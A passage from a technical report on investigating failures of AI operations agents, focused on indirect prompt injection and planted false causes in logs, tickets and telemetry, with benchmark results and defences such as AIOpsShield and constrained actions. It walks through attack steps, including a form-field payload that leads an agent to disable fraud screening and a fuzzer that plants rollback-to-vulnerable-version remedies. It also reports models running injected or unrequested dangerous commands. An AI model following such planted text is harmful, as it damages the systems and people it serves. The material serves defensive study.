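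Restoring a saved copy of the agent's state does not necessarily solve this. Wang and colleagues estimate that restoring the state from just before the fault would have been enough in 35 runs. In 56, the fault was in the plan, the task description or a stopping rule, so the restored agent would have repeated it.

Their study also found failures that began in the harness. A text search of all 184 Who&When runs showed that in 26 of the 58 Magentic-One runs (45%), the model provider's content filter had rejected a call from the orchestrator and ended the work. In 25 of these, the harness then issued a final answer that no agent had produced. The collection's human annotators blamed an agent other than the orchestrator in 21 of the 25. Those labels also distort tests of automated attribution methods that use them. An investigator should therefore check whether a model call produced the final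 answer before looking for the agent that got it wrong.

The figures on evidence and fault origins depend on Claude's annotations, but the harness finding does not. Wang and colleagues report no agreement rate with human annotators, and Claude rated its own confidence as high for only 38 of the 95 runs. For 88 runs, they compared Claude's fault origins with the human labels in Who&When, which mark the step whose correction would have avoided the failure. Claude's origin matched the labeled step in 40 runs, came earlier in 37 and came later in 11. Some difference is expected, because a fault can precede the decisive mistake.

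The tasks were general assistance and programming in sandboxes, so the percentages may not hold for operations agents. The study also includes no successful runs. Agents that succeed may ignore contradicting observations too, so the 72% does not measure how well such observations distinguish failed runs from successful ones.

*Towards In-Depth Root Cause Localization for Microservices with Multi-Agent Recursion-of-Thought* (2026) examined 100 failed diagnoses by a single model with tools for logs, metrics and request traces. In 8 cases, the model found explicit evidence of the true cause but left it out of the answer. In 35, it passed over the true cause because of irrelevant or misleading evidence. In the other 57, it stopped before it reached the true cause.

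The harness can also keep an agent from seeing the decisive evidence. *Free to Look, Free to Reason* (Bi and Zhang, 2026) compared simple harnesses, which let the model choose its own steps, with five published agents that follow partly fixed procedures. On 90 microservice failures, the simple harnesses were 65–77% accurate with three mid-tier models, while the published agents were 16–53% accurate. In a case study, the fixed steps skipped the evidence that would have identified the cause. When an agent has overlooked a source, the investigator should check whether the harness allowed the agent to look at it.

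### Comparing metrics, request traces and logs

Bilal and colleagues propose an automatic check for disagreement between kinds of telemetry. The harness reduces the metrics, request traces and logs to comparable views φₘ, φₜ and φₗ, and accepts them as consistent if the distance between them is no greater than a threshold δ:

Consistent = 1 if d(φₘ, φₜ, φₗ) ≤ δ, and 0 otherwise

The operator sets δ in advance, using telemetry known to be sound. A failed check leads to further confirmation or reduces what the agent may do alone.

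In the checkout incident, a useful view is the share of response time that checkout spends on database calls. A low share supports the rollback, and a high share counts against it. Let d be the largest difference between any two views, and let δ be 0.10. The readings in the table are invented.

| Situation | Metrics | Request traces | Logs | d | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Version 42 is slow and the telemetry is sound | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.06 | 0.03 | Consistent |
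| Version 42 is slow, but the log records only slow database calls | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.60 | 0.55 | Inconsistent |
| Requests wait for a database connection, and a shared timer leaves out the wait | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.06 | 0.03 | Consistent |

In the second situation, the check prevents an immediate rollback that would have been correct. The agent can resolve the conflict by finding out which calls the log covers.

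The third situation is more dangerous. Another program has taken most of the database's connections, so checkout's requests queue for one. All three kinds of telemetry get their timings from the same software library, whose timer starts only after a request gets a connection, so the waiting time appears as time spent inside checkout. Because all three agree, the check passes and the agent rolls back a healthy release.

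Bilal and colleagues acknowledge that correlated sensors may agree and still be wrong. Suppose each of the three views is wrong 5% of the time. If the errors were independent, all three would be wrong in one case in 8,000. But if the shared timer is faulty 2% of the time, all three are wrong in at least one case in 50. A fourth reading from the same library would not help, but the database's own count of open connections would, because it does not pass through the faulty timer.

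### When to stop for lack of evidence

An agent doesn't have enough evidence when the remaining possible states call for different actions and it cannot tell them apart well enough to act safely. If a permitted query would give different results in those states, the agent should run it. If no such query exists, or the agent has run out of time, it should hand the task to a person, along with the trace and the open question.

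How much certainty is enough depends on the action. Let p be the probability that the diagnosis is right, B the benefit of acting on a right diagnosis, and H the harm of acting on a wrong one, both compared with handing over. Acting has the higher expected value when pB > (1 − p)H, which gives

p > H / (B + H).

With B = 4, the threshold is 20% for a rollback that is easy to reverse (H = 1) and 80% for a database restart that could lose payments (H = 16). The rule is only as reliable as the estimate of p, and Bilal and colleagues caution that a model's stated confidence is not automatically calibrated, so it may not match how often the model is right.

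They therefore recommend explicit stop rules that a machine can enforce. The triggers include an exhausted budget, missing required evidence, repeated contradictory observations and an ambiguity the agent cannot resolve. For changes that could affect much of the system, they also suggest that the agent keep competing hypotheses open and run at least one test that could disprove its preferred one.

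To measure whether an agent stops at the right times, they propose a score:

StopScore = P(stop | insufficient evidence) − P(stop | sufficient evidence)

Their illustration uses 100 replayed incidents. Half contain enough evidence, and the other half lack one required kind. If the agent stops in 42 of the 50 incidents with insufficient evidence and in 6 of the 50 with sufficient evidence, the score is

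42/50 − 6/50 = 0.84 − 0.12 = 0.72.

These numbers are hypothetical, and the score is a proposal, not an experimental result. The score ranges from −1 to 1, and an agent that always stops or never stops scores 0.

Agents with the same score can differ in important ways, so Bilal and colleagues want both rates reported. An agent that stops in 36 of the 50 insufficient cases and in none of the others also scores 0.72, but it misses 14 cases where it should have stopped. How useful a stop is also depends on how often evidence is insufficient. If evidence were insufficient in 50 of 1,000 incidents, the agent in the illustration would stop correctly 42 times and unnecessarily 114 times. Engineers who receive mostly unnecessary escalations may start to ignore them.

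### Signals of ignored evidence

The most direct signal is **a conflicting observation that the agent never mentions again**. For example, the agent might blame the database even though an earlier request-trace query showed normal database calls. The investigator checks whether any later text or tool call addresses that result. Text search alone is not enough, because the investigator must judge which observations conflict with the diagnosis. Even if nothing later addresses the result, the agent may have considered it without writing about it.

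**Doubt that the agent voices and then drops** is easier to search for. An investigator can look for phrases such as "unverified" or "assuming that", then check whether a later step tested the assumption. Sun and colleagues use a similar measure, which requires the agent, after recognising a conflict, to make a new tool call, avoid exact repeats and finish within its step limit. But their measure counts any new call, even an irrelevant one. In the checkout run, a query about disk space would count as a new call, though it would not resolve a doubt about the database.

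A third signal is **a diagnosis that cites one source when others were available**. To detect it, the investigator compares the sources behind the final diagnosis with the tools the agent could have used. Relying on one source also means an attacker can determine the diagnosis by planting a single false reading. One source can be enough, though, as when a deployment record shows who released version 42. Citing several sources adds little assurance if they all get their data from the same component, so the investigator needs to know where each reading originated.

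The last signal is **confidence that rises without new evidence**. The harness can measure it by prompting the agent for a probability at fixed points. For example, an agent might put the chance of a database fault at 60% after step 4 and 90% after step 7, though the steps between only repeat its own summary. It may have noticed an implication of something it had already read, in which case it should be able to cite that evidence. Otherwise, it may have counted its own restatement as further support.

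## Instructions hidden in logs and tickets

Attackers can also plant bad evidence. A customer of the online shop has no account on its servers, but may still get a command run there by typing text that an operations agent later reads.

### From a form field to a command

Suppose an attacker wants the shop to stop screening payments for fraud. An indirect prompt injection could work as follows:

1. The attacker types a passage into the delivery-note field of the checkout form. It imitates the end of an incident report, cites a made-up runbook number, and gives turning off the fraud check as the remedy for slow payments.
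2. The passage is too long for the field, so checkout raises an error. The error line in the log includes the rejected input, because engineers usually need to see what caused an error.
3. The alarm at 14:10 starts the agent, which queries checkout's error log.
4. The harness adds the log lines to the model's context, next to the operator's instructions.
5. The model is looking for a remedy and finds one in the log. It writes a tool call that turns off the fraud check.
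6. The harness runs the call with the agent's permissions.

A support form offers a shorter route, because it copies the customer's complaint straight into a ticket and no error has to occur.

The weakness is in step 4. According to *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (2026), many applications put instructions and outside data into a single natural-language context, with no reliable way to separate them. *Who Is Your Agent Serving?* (2026) describes the result as a mismatch of authority, in which text influences what the agent does even though its source has no right to direct the agent.

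*Poisoning the Watchtower* (Pandey and Bhujang, 2026) lists other fields that outsiders can write to, including web addresses, request contents, domain-name lookups and attempted user names. In *Agentic Cloud Decoys*, Manivannan and Alharthi (2026) built an agent that investigates any contact with a decoy storage area, which no legitimate user has reason to touch. They point out that attackers can also use the decoy to leave text for the agent.

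Planted instructions are particularly hard to handle in operational text because genuine runbooks and resolved tickets also contain commands. An email assistant can treat any command in a message as suspect, but an operations agent is supposed to carry out some of the remedies it reads. A planted remedy can have the same wording as a real one. The difference is who wrote it, which the wording doesn't reliably reveal.

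### How often agents run a planted command

*LogJack* (Shah, 2026) tested this attack on agents that debug cloud systems. The benchmark has 42 planted texts, called payloads, in application logs, error reports, build output and similar records. An injected command appears in 32 of them, and the other 10 are harmless controls. Shah ran eight models on every payload five times under each of three prompts, so each model had 160 attack trials per prompt.

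The active prompt told the model that it could investigate and fix problems. The passive prompt added that it should report its findings and not execute any fixes. The "encouraged" prompt required the model to use its tools and carry out any fix directly. The harness intercepted all commands, so none ran. It ended a trial at the first command that matched a list of dangerous patterns, such as changing access rights or deleting data.

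| Model | Injected command verbatim, active | Any dangerous command, active | Dangerous command on harmless controls, active | Injected command verbatim, passive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 86.2% | 99.4% | 44% | 30.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 53.8% | 88.1% | 2% | 1.9% |
| GPT-4o | 52.5% | 62.5% | 2% | 0% |
| Qwen3 Coder Next | 33.1% | 41.2% | 0% | 0.6% |
| Devstral 2 123B | 15.6% | 57.5% | 4% | 0% |
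| Kimi K2.5 | 11.9% | 42.5% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 8.8% | 15.6% | 18% | 0.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0% | 19.4% | 0% | 0% |

A trial counts as verbatim only if its first dangerous command exactly matches the injected one. None of Sonnet 4.6's 160 trials met that standard, but in 31 of them it issued some dangerous command. Shah attributes these to investigation and repair commands that the model wrote itself under the influence of the planted context. The harness stopped each of these trials at the first dangerous command, so it is unknown whether Sonnet would have run the injected command next.

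The harmless controls help show how much of this behaviour the attack caused. Sonnet issued no dangerous commands in 50 control trials, which suggests that the injections did influence it. Opus 4.6 issued a dangerous command in 18% of control trials, about as often as under attack, so much of its wider "influence" may be its usual behaviour. Some controls were reports of resolved incidents that listed completed repair steps, which an agent should not repeat. Llama issued dangerous commands in 44% of control trials, so it could damage a system without any attacker.

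These wider counts are rough because Shah sorted commands with text patterns and did not validate the sorting. Even a reasonable change to access rights would count as dangerous. The results are also less certain than 160 trials would suggest, because there were few payloads and five trials on the same payload provide less information than trials on five different ones.

The passive prompt reduced verbatim execution to below 2% for every model except Llama, whose rate was 30%. The prompt is useful for an agent that only diagnoses, but Llama's result shows that it does not replace removing the write tools. An agent that must also make repairs cannot work under it. Stronger encouragement to act had mixed effects. On the six payloads that would have run an attacker's code, GPT-4o complied in 22 of 30 trials under the active prompt and 28 under the encouraged one, while Llama's count fell from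 29 to 19. Neither Claude model complied with any of the six under any prompt.

The payload's disguise made a large difference. GPT-4o did not follow a payload with an obvious "override" marker in any of five trials, but followed one that cited an invented operating procedure in all five. Devstral justified one change to access rights by stating that the logs documented the resolution.

### Filters, and models that notice the attack

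Commercial filters caught almost none of these attacks. Azure Prompt Shield flagged one of the 32 attack payloads, the one with the obvious marker. Google Cloud's Model Armor flagged none. An open-source classifier from ProtectAI flagged one attack and one harmless control, and the Amazon filter did not inspect tool results. Shah reports that the filters detected the same payloads when they appeared without the surrounding log format. Timestamps, service names and error messages probably make the planted text look like ordinary operational content.

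A filter that correctly detects injections can still make an agent fail its task if it discards everything it flags. Help Net Security's *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (2026) describes a test of PromptGuard, which discards a whole document when it detects an injection. Under one attack on a small model, the agent protected by PromptGuard finished the user's task only 16.19% of the time, because the discarded documents also held data it needed. In the checkout incident, discarding the poisoned error log would remove the genuine errors along with the attacker's text.

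A model can flag an attack and still issue a dangerous command. In LogJack, Gemini 2.5 Pro flagged one payload as suspicious and removed a web address that would have sent data to an outsider. It then issued the rest of the command, which changed a production setting. Shah calls this "sanitize and execute".

The totals for the Claude models are weaker evidence of the same behaviour. Sonnet 4.6 noticed the injection in 115 active trials and issued a dangerous command in 31, while Opus 4.6 noticed it in 128 and issued one in 25. Shah treats this as evidence that detection and resistance are separate abilities, but each model's two totals add up to less than its 160 active trials. The dangerous commands could therefore all have come from trials in which the model didn't notice the injection, and checking this would require the individual traces.

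### Assistants that read attack traffic

Security teams face a more direct version of the problem, because their logs record what attackers send. A single web request can contain an attempt to break into a database and an instruction for the analyst's assistant to treat the request as harmless. Pandey and Bhujang tested GPT-4o mini, a small and now old model, on synthetic security logs. The model had no tools and only classified log entries, summarised them or recommended a response. Each combination of task, attack and defence included 120 malicious entries, all carrying planted text.

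Pandey and Bhujang compared four kinds of planted text. Direct overrides were commands for the model to ignore its instructions. "Persona hijacks" were written as if they came from a security administrator. "Context manipulation" imitated the end of the log, then added a verdict that the entry was harmless. The fourth kind only looked like encoded data, and it never succeeded. Direct overrides also failed in every classification trial, although a simulator they had based on earlier research predicted a 92% success rate without defences. An operator who tests only with direct overrides may therefore wrongly conclude that an assistant is safe.

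The table gives average success rates across the three tasks. The last column is calculated from the published results and leaves out the two weak kinds of text.

| Defence mode | What the defence adds | All four kinds | Persona hijacks and context manipulation only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive | Nothing; plain log fields in the prompt | 26.6% | 50.5% |
| Structured | Tags around each field and a warning that fields are untrusted data | 17.3% | 33.2% |
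| Sanitized | Structured mode plus removal of suspicious phrases | 13.2% | 22.5% |
| Constrained | Structured mode plus a fixed set of permitted answers | 11.8% | 23.5% |

An attacker would presumably use the kinds of text that work, so the last column better reflects the remaining risk. The defences also helped some tasks more than others. When the model classified entries, persona hijacks succeeded 68% of the time without a defence and 15% with structured prompts, but 33% when the model also had to choose from fixed answers. Limiting the answers prevents stray text in the output, but the model still reads the false claim before it chooses.

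Summaries were the easiest output to manipulate. Without defences, context manipulation succeeded in 96% of them, and none of those summaries contained an explicit "benign" label. They left out the attack, played it down or concluded that no action was needed. An investigator who searches the output for a false label would miss nearly all of these cases, so the summary has to be compared with the raw entries. These rates may be quite different for a current model or for real logs.

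### Injection rates for newer models

Several models tested in LogJack have successors, and developers and independent testers have published newer prompt injection results. These tests mostly cover coding, general tool use and computer use, so they are only indirect evidence about logs and tickets. Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection*, quotes Anthropic's results for Claude Opus 5 and several competitors. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gives results on 1,810 attacks selected by Gray Swan, a company that tests models for safety.

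Gray Swan also publishes results in its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, independently of developers. The injection figures in the table come from two news reports on the tracker, iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* and Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores*. Each rate is the chance that at least one of 15 attempts succeeds.

| Source of results | Model | Success within 15 attempts |
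|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, quoted by Schneier | Claude Opus 5 | 2.0% |
| | Claude Opus 4.8 | 5.5% |
| | Muse Spark | 16.5% |
| | GPT-5.6 Sol | 20.0% |
| OpenAI | GPT-6 Astra | 8.5% |
| | GPT-5.6 Sol | 27.0% |
| Gray Swan | Gemini 4 Argon | 2.3% |
| | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 64.7% |
| | Nemotron 3.5 Super VL | 94.3% |

GPT-5.6 Sol scored 20.0% in one developer's results and 27.0% in the other's, probably because the sets of attacks differed. Rates from different sources are not directly comparable, but the gaps between models within each set are large. An organisation that hosts an open-weight model such as Nemotron to keep its logs in-house should not expect it to resist attacks as well as the best closed models do.

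OpenAI also reports that Astra withstood 99.79% of indirect attacks in internal tests, up from 96.23%. OpenAI trained Astra against an automated attacker from the same programme that supplied the tests, so the Gray Swan result is probably the better guide to unfamiliar attacks.

The number of attempts matters for operations agents because an outsider can write a new log line with every request. If each attempt succeeded independently with probability p, the chance of at least one success in k attempts would be

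P(success within k) = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ.

A single attack attempt against Opus 5 succeeds 0.2% of the time, so the formula gives about 3% for 15 attempts. The reported rate is lower, at 2.0%, as expected if attacks succeed easily in some scenarios and almost never in others. An average can therefore hide a scenario in which the attacker usually succeeds. An attempt also can only work if the agent reads it, and many suspicious lines in one log may make the attack easier to notice.

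Rates also depend heavily on the setting. Opus 4.6 ran 8.8% of LogJack's injected commands verbatim, but VentureBeat reports that it resisted all 200 attempts in a coding test. When it operated a graphical interface without safeguards, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and at least one of 200 succeeded 78.6% of the time. In *ENT-IPI Bench*, Cohen and Segal (2026) tested eight models as enterprise agents in 147 attack scenarios, and every model failed in most of them. Their employer sells AI security products, so this result needs independent confirmation. Still, the result is a reason to doubt that the lowest published rates apply everywhere.

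The number of attacks a developer has tested against is not a good measure of safety either. Help Net Security reports that researchers retrained copies of a small model on attacks from two automated tools. Attacks later succeeded in up to 19 of 40 difficult tasks against the copy trained on 7,132 successful attacks, and in up to 11 against the copy trained on 4,282. The researchers suspect that the larger collection mostly repeated a few tricks in new words. Forty tasks is a small sample, but the larger collection gave the weaker defence in three of the four setups tested.

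Willison (2026) discusses an Opus 4.6 assistant that withstood 6,000 attempts to extract its secrets by email. If future attempts resembled those, the 95% upper limit on their success rate would be about 3/6,000, or 0.05%. A new technique could succeed more often, and Willison still advises against production systems in which an injection could do irreversible damage. The assistant's prompt also forbade it to run any command from an email. An operations agent cannot apply that rule to everything it reads, because it needs to run commands from its runbooks.

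### Linking the action to its source

An investigator who suspects an injection can start by looking for **write actions with an argument that matches text in a field outsiders can write to**. For example, if the agent turned off the fraud check and a customer's delivery note contains the name of that setting, the note may have caused the action.

But text matching alone would also flag the sound run, in which the agent rolled checkout back to version 41. The release list contained that number, and the runbook recommended a rollback. An agent normally gets its arguments from what it reads, so nearly every well-founded action matches some earlier text.

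Provenance separates the two cases. For an argument a, let F(a) be the set of fields that the agent read before the action and that contain a. The two tests are then

text match: F(a) ≠ ∅
provenance signal: F(a) ≠ ∅, and outsiders can write to every field in F(a).

| Write action | Where the key argument appeared | Text match | Provenance signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roll back to version 41 | Deployment record | Yes | No |
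| Turn off the fraud check | Only in the customer's text within an error line | Yes | Yes |
| Cancel stuck order 5512 at the customer's request | Only in the customer's ticket | Yes | Yes, a false alarm |
| Roll back to version 38, as planted text recommends | Planted text and deployment record | Yes | No, a missed attack |

The agent can avoid the false alarm by looking up order 5512 in the shop's own records before it cancels anything. The missed attack is harder to catch because the deployment record confirms that version 38 existed but gives no reason to restore it. The investigator therefore also has to check where the recommendation came from and whether that source had the authority to make it.

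This analysis requires knowing where each field or passage came from, not just each file. If the logging software merges the programmer's message and the customer's input into one string, the investigator may not be able to separate them later. A complaint can look like staff text after a support engineer pastes it into an internal note or an agent summarizes it. Text that the agent stored during an earlier run may have no record of the outside source it came from.

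Manivannan and Alharthi propose separating the fields that the cloud provider generates from those that the client supplies. The harness would limit the length of client text, escape its special characters and mark it as data, while the software that links events would use only the provider's fields. Their prototype implements only the restriction on linking events. Marking text as data would still rely on the model to ignore any instructions in it, and a third of the more effective attacks on GPT-4o mini succeeded despite such marking. Microsoft's FIDES, mentioned in PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots*, instead uses information-flow control, which enforces fixed rules about where data from a given source may go.

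The matching test also misses commands that the model rewords, and planted explanations that contain no commands. It needs the text of tool arguments and results, which OpenTelemetry's conventions leave out by default.

Another signal is **an action the task did not call for**. The agent had to find out why payments were slow, so an attempt to create a new administrator account would stand out. The researchers in the retraining experiment built a defence on this idea, in which the model checks whether each action serves the user's request before taking it. Help Net Security reports that standard attacks against it succeeded less than 0.5% of the time on average, although attackers who kept revising their text for about 250 tries succeeded in up to 10% of the 40 difficult tasks. The signal is weaker in operations than in office work, because an attacker can present a planted remedy as the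 fix for the problem the agent is investigating. Sound investigations also change direction, for example from checkout to its database.

The easiest signal to search for is **the model remarking that content is suspicious and then complying with it**. The investigator searches the model's output for words such as "injection" or "untrusted", then compares later write actions with the suspicious passage. Part of the command may be missing, as in Gemini's edited version, so the comparison should cover individual arguments as well as the full text. A remark followed by an unrelated repair is a false alarm. The signal depends on the model noticing the attack. Llama, which ran the injected command most often in LogJack, did not flag an injection in any of its 160 active trials.

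## False evidence planted in telemetry

An attacker can also mislead an operations agent without giving it instructions. Suppose version 38 of the checkout service has a known security hole. The attacker sends the shop malformed orders containing a false statement that every release after 38 loses its connection to the payment database. The shop rejects the orders and records their text in the error log. An agent looking for the cause of the errors could accept this explanation and roll back to version 38, which would reopen the hole.

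An injected instruction gives the agent a new task, such as turning off the fraud check, whereas an agent misled by a planted cause keeps its original task and reasons coherently from a false premise. If version 42 had actually lost its connection, an engineer might have rolled it back too. A planted cause can therefore mislead even an agent that refuses every instruction it finds in a log.

*SIR* (2026), a paper on automated attacks against agents that operate computers, gives an example with Gemini 3.5 Flash. A forum comment describes a build error and mentions a step that fixed it for the commenter. The step actually deletes the last line of a user's file. The comment suggests the step only to readers who see the same error. The agent then runs into that error, which seems to confirm the comment, and carries out the step.

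A false premise can also reach an agent outside telemetry. *You're Right, Let Me Fix It* (2026) studies agents that respond to false accusations about correct work with harmful corrections, such as a rollback, a deletion or weaker security. Its threat model includes accusations that involve no attacker, because an agent cannot observe intent. An honest but mistaken ticket and a planted one can leave identical agent traces, so an investigator may not be able to determine intent from the traces either.

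### From reconnaissance to remedy

In *When AIOps Become "AI Oops"*, Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and colleagues (2026) describe AIOpsDoom, a tool they built to automate this attack on operations agents. They assume the attacker is an outsider who can use only the target's public interface and doesn't know which model or agent the target runs, which inputs reach its telemetry, or whether a person approves the remedies. They also assume the defender doesn't know about this kind of attack. The attack requires only that the target have an operations agent, a public interface, and at least one telemetry record that repeats something outsiders submit.

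The attacker first scans the target's public services to find out what software it runs, and chooses a remedy that would weaken the system. A language model writes a short text that pairs this remedy with a cause that fits the expected alarm. A crawler then lists the kinds of request that the public interface accepts, and a fuzzer, which is a program that sends malformed input, puts the text into the fields of these requests. Many of the requests fail, which gets the text into the telemetry. The burst of errors also sets off an alarm and starts the agent. If the agent finds the text and someone carries out its remedy, the attacker can exploit the weakened system.

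The attacker causes the errors and also plants an explanation for them. The errors are real, so metrics, request traces and logs can all show them, and a check that compares these sources would pass.

The planted text also names a remedy, so it differs from an injected instruction only in degree. In an extended version of the paper (2025), Pasquini and colleagues add that the tool labels the text as a solution or a human's hint. They did not test planting a false cause alone and leaving the agent to work out the remedy.

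In one run on a social network application, the alarm reported many "not found" errors. The agent read several metrics and then the web server's logs, where the attacker had planted a claim that the server's outdated support for encryption caused the errors, and a recommendation to upgrade from a software source that the attacker controlled. The agent adopted both. The explanation was weak, because a server that answers "not found" over an encrypted connection has already set up that connection.

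The agent also looked up the server's exact version, which was not in the planted text, and reported it correctly in the diagnosis. This made the diagnosis look as if the agent had verified it. Manivannan and Alharthi describe a similar risk in security investigations, where invented signs of an attack gain credibility because the rest of the report is well grounded.

### Success rates and detectors

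Pasquini and colleagues tested two agent designs, ReAct and Flash, with GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, both now old. They used the three applications in AIOpsLab, a benchmark for operations agents. The attacker wanted the agent to add a malicious software source, return a service to a vulnerable version, or weaken a security setting. The team ran each of the 36 combinations five times, for a total of 180 runs. A run counted as a successful attack if another language model judged that the agent's final remedy matched the attacker's. The team checked 20 of these judgements by hand and found no errors.

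The attack succeeded in 162 runs (90%). The table adds up the results that Pasquini and colleagues report for each combination in the extended version. The last column shows how many telemetry entries with planted text the tool produced per 100 requests.

| Application | Success with GPT-4o | Success with GPT-4.1 | Planted entries per 100 requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Social network | 30 of 30 | 28 of 30 | 75.3 |
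| Online shop | 28 of 30 | 27 of 30 | 5.5 |
| Hotel booking | 28 of 30 | 21 of 30 | 21.8 |

Few requests to the online shop left planted text in the telemetry, but the attack still succeeded in 92% of runs because the agent only had to read one entry containing it. The hotel system was the hardest to attack because outsiders could write only to the web addresses in its request traces, and URL encoding garbled the text.

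GPT-4.1 was more resistant than GPT-4o, so current models may do better. Developers' published injection rates for newer models don't show whether they do, because those tests mostly measure whether a model follows planted instructions rather than whether it believes a plausible false claim.

The 90% measures what the agents proposed, not how many of these remedies an engineer would have approved. The applications also had no real faults, so the planted cause did not have to compete with evidence for a real one. That probably made the attack easier, although an attacker can choose a time when nothing else is wrong.

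The attack also worked without an alarm. When the agent inspected the system on a schedule, the attack succeeded in 11 of 15 runs with Flash and GPT-4.1, the most resistant combination. In the extended version, Pasquini and colleagues also report a test in which failed logins set off the alarm. The same combination adopted the attacker's remedy in all 10 runs of that test.

For comparison, the team replaced the planted cause with ten standard injection phrases, such as orders to ignore all previous instructions. They delivered them the same way, to the easiest target, the social network with ReAct and GPT-4o. None of these attacks succeeded, and in 53.6% of cases the agent recognised the text as malicious. But the phrases were crude and unrelated to the incident. In LogJack, where the planted commands looked like operational text, GPT-4o ran about half of them verbatim, so these failures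 don't show that injected orders fail in general.

Injection detectors offered little protection. Pasquini and colleagues ran three of them on every line of system output. Microsoft's Prompt Shields and Meta's Prompt Guard 2 flagged none of the planted texts, and DataSentinel, a research detector, flagged 15%. None flagged a clean line. A detector can look for signs that a text is giving orders, but recognising a false cause would require information about the actual state of the system.

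### Removing what outsiders wrote

AIOpsShield, the defence that Pasquini and colleagues propose, removes all text written by outsiders from the telemetry before the agent reads it. It doesn't try to judge whether the text is malicious.

Before the agent goes into service, the operator runs AIOpsDoom's own crawler and fuzzer against the application, with a unique marker string in place of the planted text. Any telemetry field that then contains the marker counts as user-controlled, typically user names, requested addresses and browser identifiers. A language model then writes a template for each kind of entry with such fields, which lets software separate the user-controlled values from the rest. The templates can be wrong, so Pasquini and colleagues recommend that a person check them.

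During operation, AIOpsShield replaces each user-controlled value with a token made of a label and a number, such as "User#12". The same value always gets the same token, so the agent can see that one user name appears in fifty errors without seeing the name itself. Engineers can still read the original telemetry.

When the team repeated the attacks with AIOpsShield in place, none succeeded. The test design partly guaranteed this result, because the same fuzzer found the fields for the defence and delivered the attacks. An attacker who finds an entry point that the operator's crawler missed could still get text past the defence. Pasquini and colleagues consider this unlikely if the setup is thorough, since the operator can read the source code and add entry points by hand.

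In tests without an attack, AIOpsShield barely reduced diagnostic success. Flash with GPT-4.1 ran 12 diagnostic tasks three times each, and succeeded in 18 of 36 runs without AIOpsShield and 17 of 36 with it. But the agent failed five of the tasks every time in both conditions, so those tasks could not show whether AIOpsShield made diagnosis worse. All 12 tasks involved one of two faults, a wrong network port or a missing database user, and an agent hardly needs customers' text to diagnose these. The token would hide the cause of a fault that depends on that text, such as a checkout crash that happens only when a delivery note contains an emoji.

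AIOpsShield doesn't cover attackers who can write to the agent's other sources or install a malicious tool. It may also miss user text in telemetry that has no regular structure. Outsiders can also influence measurements without writing any text, for example by slowing the database with a flood of resource-intensive searches, which the metrics then correctly show.

### Limiting the remedies

Koutidis, Kekatos and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained-Action AI Remediation for SIEM/XDR via a NeMo-Guardrails Proxy*, mainly restrict the agent's output. Their agent investigates security alerts and can propose only six types of action: block a network address, stop a process, quarantine a file, delete a file, disable a user, or run a prepared script. The model chooses the type and supplies the argument, such as an address. Separate software checks the argument's format, builds the command from a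 template, and checks the command before sending it.

This design would stop most of AIOpsDoom's remedies even if the agent believed the planted cause. The list has no action for adding a software source, downgrading a service or changing a security setting, unless the operator has prepared a script for it. But the agent can't make legitimate repairs of this kind either. Koutidis and colleagues acknowledge that patches and configuration rollbacks would need a longer list or human approval.

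Their live test used 54 alerts from three simulated attacks, and the agent proposed 41 actions. In one attack, it correctly proposed blocking the attacker's address 36 times. In another, it proposed stopping a process but took the target from the wrong field, so the argument check would have rejected the action. In the third, an intruder was using a valid account. The agent should have proposed disabling the account, but it proposed four address blocks instead, apparently because the address was the most prominent item in the log. The researchers had set the system to require manual approval, so none of the actions ran. The test therefore doesn't show how the checks perform when actions run automatically.

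Agents tend to act on the most prominent field, which is a risk when outsiders can write to it. An attacker could plant log text claiming that a break-in comes from the payment provider's address. If the agent tries to block that address, the command passes every check, because blocking an address is an allowed action and the address is valid. The shop can then no longer take payments. AIOpsShield would remove the text if it arrived in a known user-controlled field. If the same claim arrived through a runbook, neither AIOpsShield nor the command checks would stop it.

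Koutidis and colleagues also put a filter in front of the model, which raised detection from 25.0% to 94.5% on 200 adversarial prompts made up of injected orders and jailbreaks. The filter is instructed to let through log lines that merely describe a security event, but a planted cause is written to look like such a description.

### Falsified success statistics

An attacker can mislead an agent using only false numbers. The position paper *LLM-enabled Applications Require System-Level Threat Monitoring* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a coding agent that chooses software libraries by how often code using them has run successfully. The attacker reports false failures for a secure library and false successes for a malicious one, and the agent starts recommending the malicious one. This is an illustration, not an experimental result.

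A few false reports can be enough. Suppose the secure library has 950 successes in 1,000 honest reports, a rate of 95%. If an attacker adds f false failures, the rate becomes

950 / (1,000 + f),

which falls below 80% once f reaches 188. AIOpsShield would probably not catch this, because a field that holds only "success" or "failure" has no room for the marker string.

Zhang and colleagues propose three monitoring records for such cases:

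- **Pipeline integrity.** The operator compares the events that clients sent with those that the analytics software received. A mismatch can reveal reports that someone changed or dropped on the way. If the attacker's own client sends false reports, the two counts match.
- **Source outliers.** The operator checks whether one account or source contributes an unusual share of the results. In the example, a single account behind all 188 false reports would be responsible for 79% of the 238 failures. If the attacker spreads the reports over 94 accounts, each contributes only two.
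- **Configuration audit.** The operator logs every change to the rules that define success. This would reveal, for example, that someone had redefined a "not found" response as a success.

An investigator also needs to know which statistics the agent saw when it chose a library. If the agent trace records only the recommended library, later corrections to the statistics may hide why the agent chose it.

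### Signals of a planted cause

Four signals can point to a planted cause. The table compares two attackers. The first writes only to checkout's error log. The second also submits support tickets and puts the same claim into search queries, which then appear in request traces, and uses a different account and network address for each channel.

| Signal | Attacker with one channel | Attacker with several channels | Typical false alarm |
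|---|---|---|---|
| The diagnosis rests on one field that outsiders can write to | Present | Absent, because three sources agree | A real bug that only one customer has reported |
| The alarm and the explanation have the same origin | Present if the same client caused both | Hard to establish from accounts or addresses | A customer who causes an error and then reports it |
| The agent did not confirm the cause independently | Present if the agent accepted the claim unchecked | Present, but the three sources can look like confirmation | A cause that the deployment record already establishes |
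| The remedy lowers security | Present | Present | A necessary rollback to an older version |

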